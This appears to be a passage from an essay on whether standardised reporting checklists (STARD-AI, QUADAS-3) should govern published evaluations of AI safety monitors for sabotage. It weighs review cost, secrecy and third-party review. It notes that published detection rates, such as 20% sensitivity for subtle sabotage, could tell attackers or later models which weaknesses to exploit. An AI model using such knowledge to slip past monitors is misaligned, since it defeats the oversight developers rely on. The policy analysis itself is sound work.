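Even these reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they had no separate set of transcripts or labels to check. A STARD-style report could have given the public more information without revealing the secret examples, such as the number of cases at each difficulty level and the share that the monitor caught. But it would not have helped if Anthropic's own labels were wrong.

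### Would a checklist improve anything?

The evidence that reporting guidelines help is modest. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) write in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that guidelines seem to make research reports more complete, particularly when researchers know about them. That claim is about guidelines in general, and complete reporting does not fix a badly designed study. Reporting rules would help with AI monitors only if readers noticed the flaws or developers avoided flaws they would otherwise have to admit.

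Researchers can also claim to follow a checklist without doing so in any useful sense. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis*, a study of brain scans, states that its researchers selected and followed STARD-AI after searching a collection of guidelines in January 2022. The finished guideline was published only in 2025. The researchers may have worked from the protocol or a draft, but a reader who saw only the name would assume that they had met the final standard.

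Publishing the completed checklist would partly remedy this. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD reporting checklist*, advise authors to include it as a supplement so that readers can find the information and see how the authors interpreted the guidance. The STARD-AI items above come from a checklist that another study's authors had filled in. They left nine lines blank, including those for the intended sample size, commercial interests and the availability of data and code. A reader can't tell whether the authors had nothing to report or skipped those lines, but can see which items to ask about.

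Having someone other than the developer judge the risk of bias would help even more. QUADAS-3 has space for reviewers to explain each judgment, which makes it harder to give good ratings without thinking.

Developers may also object to the time required. In the example report, reviewers read 2,200 harmless sessions once and 360 staged ones three times, or 3,280 readings in total. At 15 minutes each, that is 820 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. This would usually be too much for a research prototype.

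Many of the other items take almost no effort, though, because a developer already knows which versions it tested, how it set the threshold and how many cases it left out. The laborious items could apply only to monitors that a company cites as a reason its models are safe to use. A paper on a new kind of probe could report just the easy ones and state plainly that it tested only blatant cases. STARD already has a shorter version for abstracts, which is a precedent for a reduced list.

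The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. An attacker who reads that a monitor has 20% sensitivity for subtle sabotage learns what to try. If the monitor watches a company's own models, later models might learn about its weaknesses from published reports in their training data. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

A company can report most of the items without revealing the details that would help an attacker most. It can publish counts, dates, error rates and the way it chose its cases while withholding its prompts, the threshold and examples of successful evasion. If it considers even the results broken down by difficulty too sensitive, it can show them to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's assessment.

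Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that relying on reviewers alone would not be enough. If the public sees only a reviewer's overall verdict, it cannot tell whether the reviewer was competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra adds that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Secrecy about how well monitors work therefore also slows other companies' efforts to build better ones. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR withheld its own prompts when it published the methods of an investigation.

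Under the terms of METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. As a compromise, a company that withholds part of a monitor's results could accept the same terms and also let the reviewer say whether the missing results were better or worse than the published ones.
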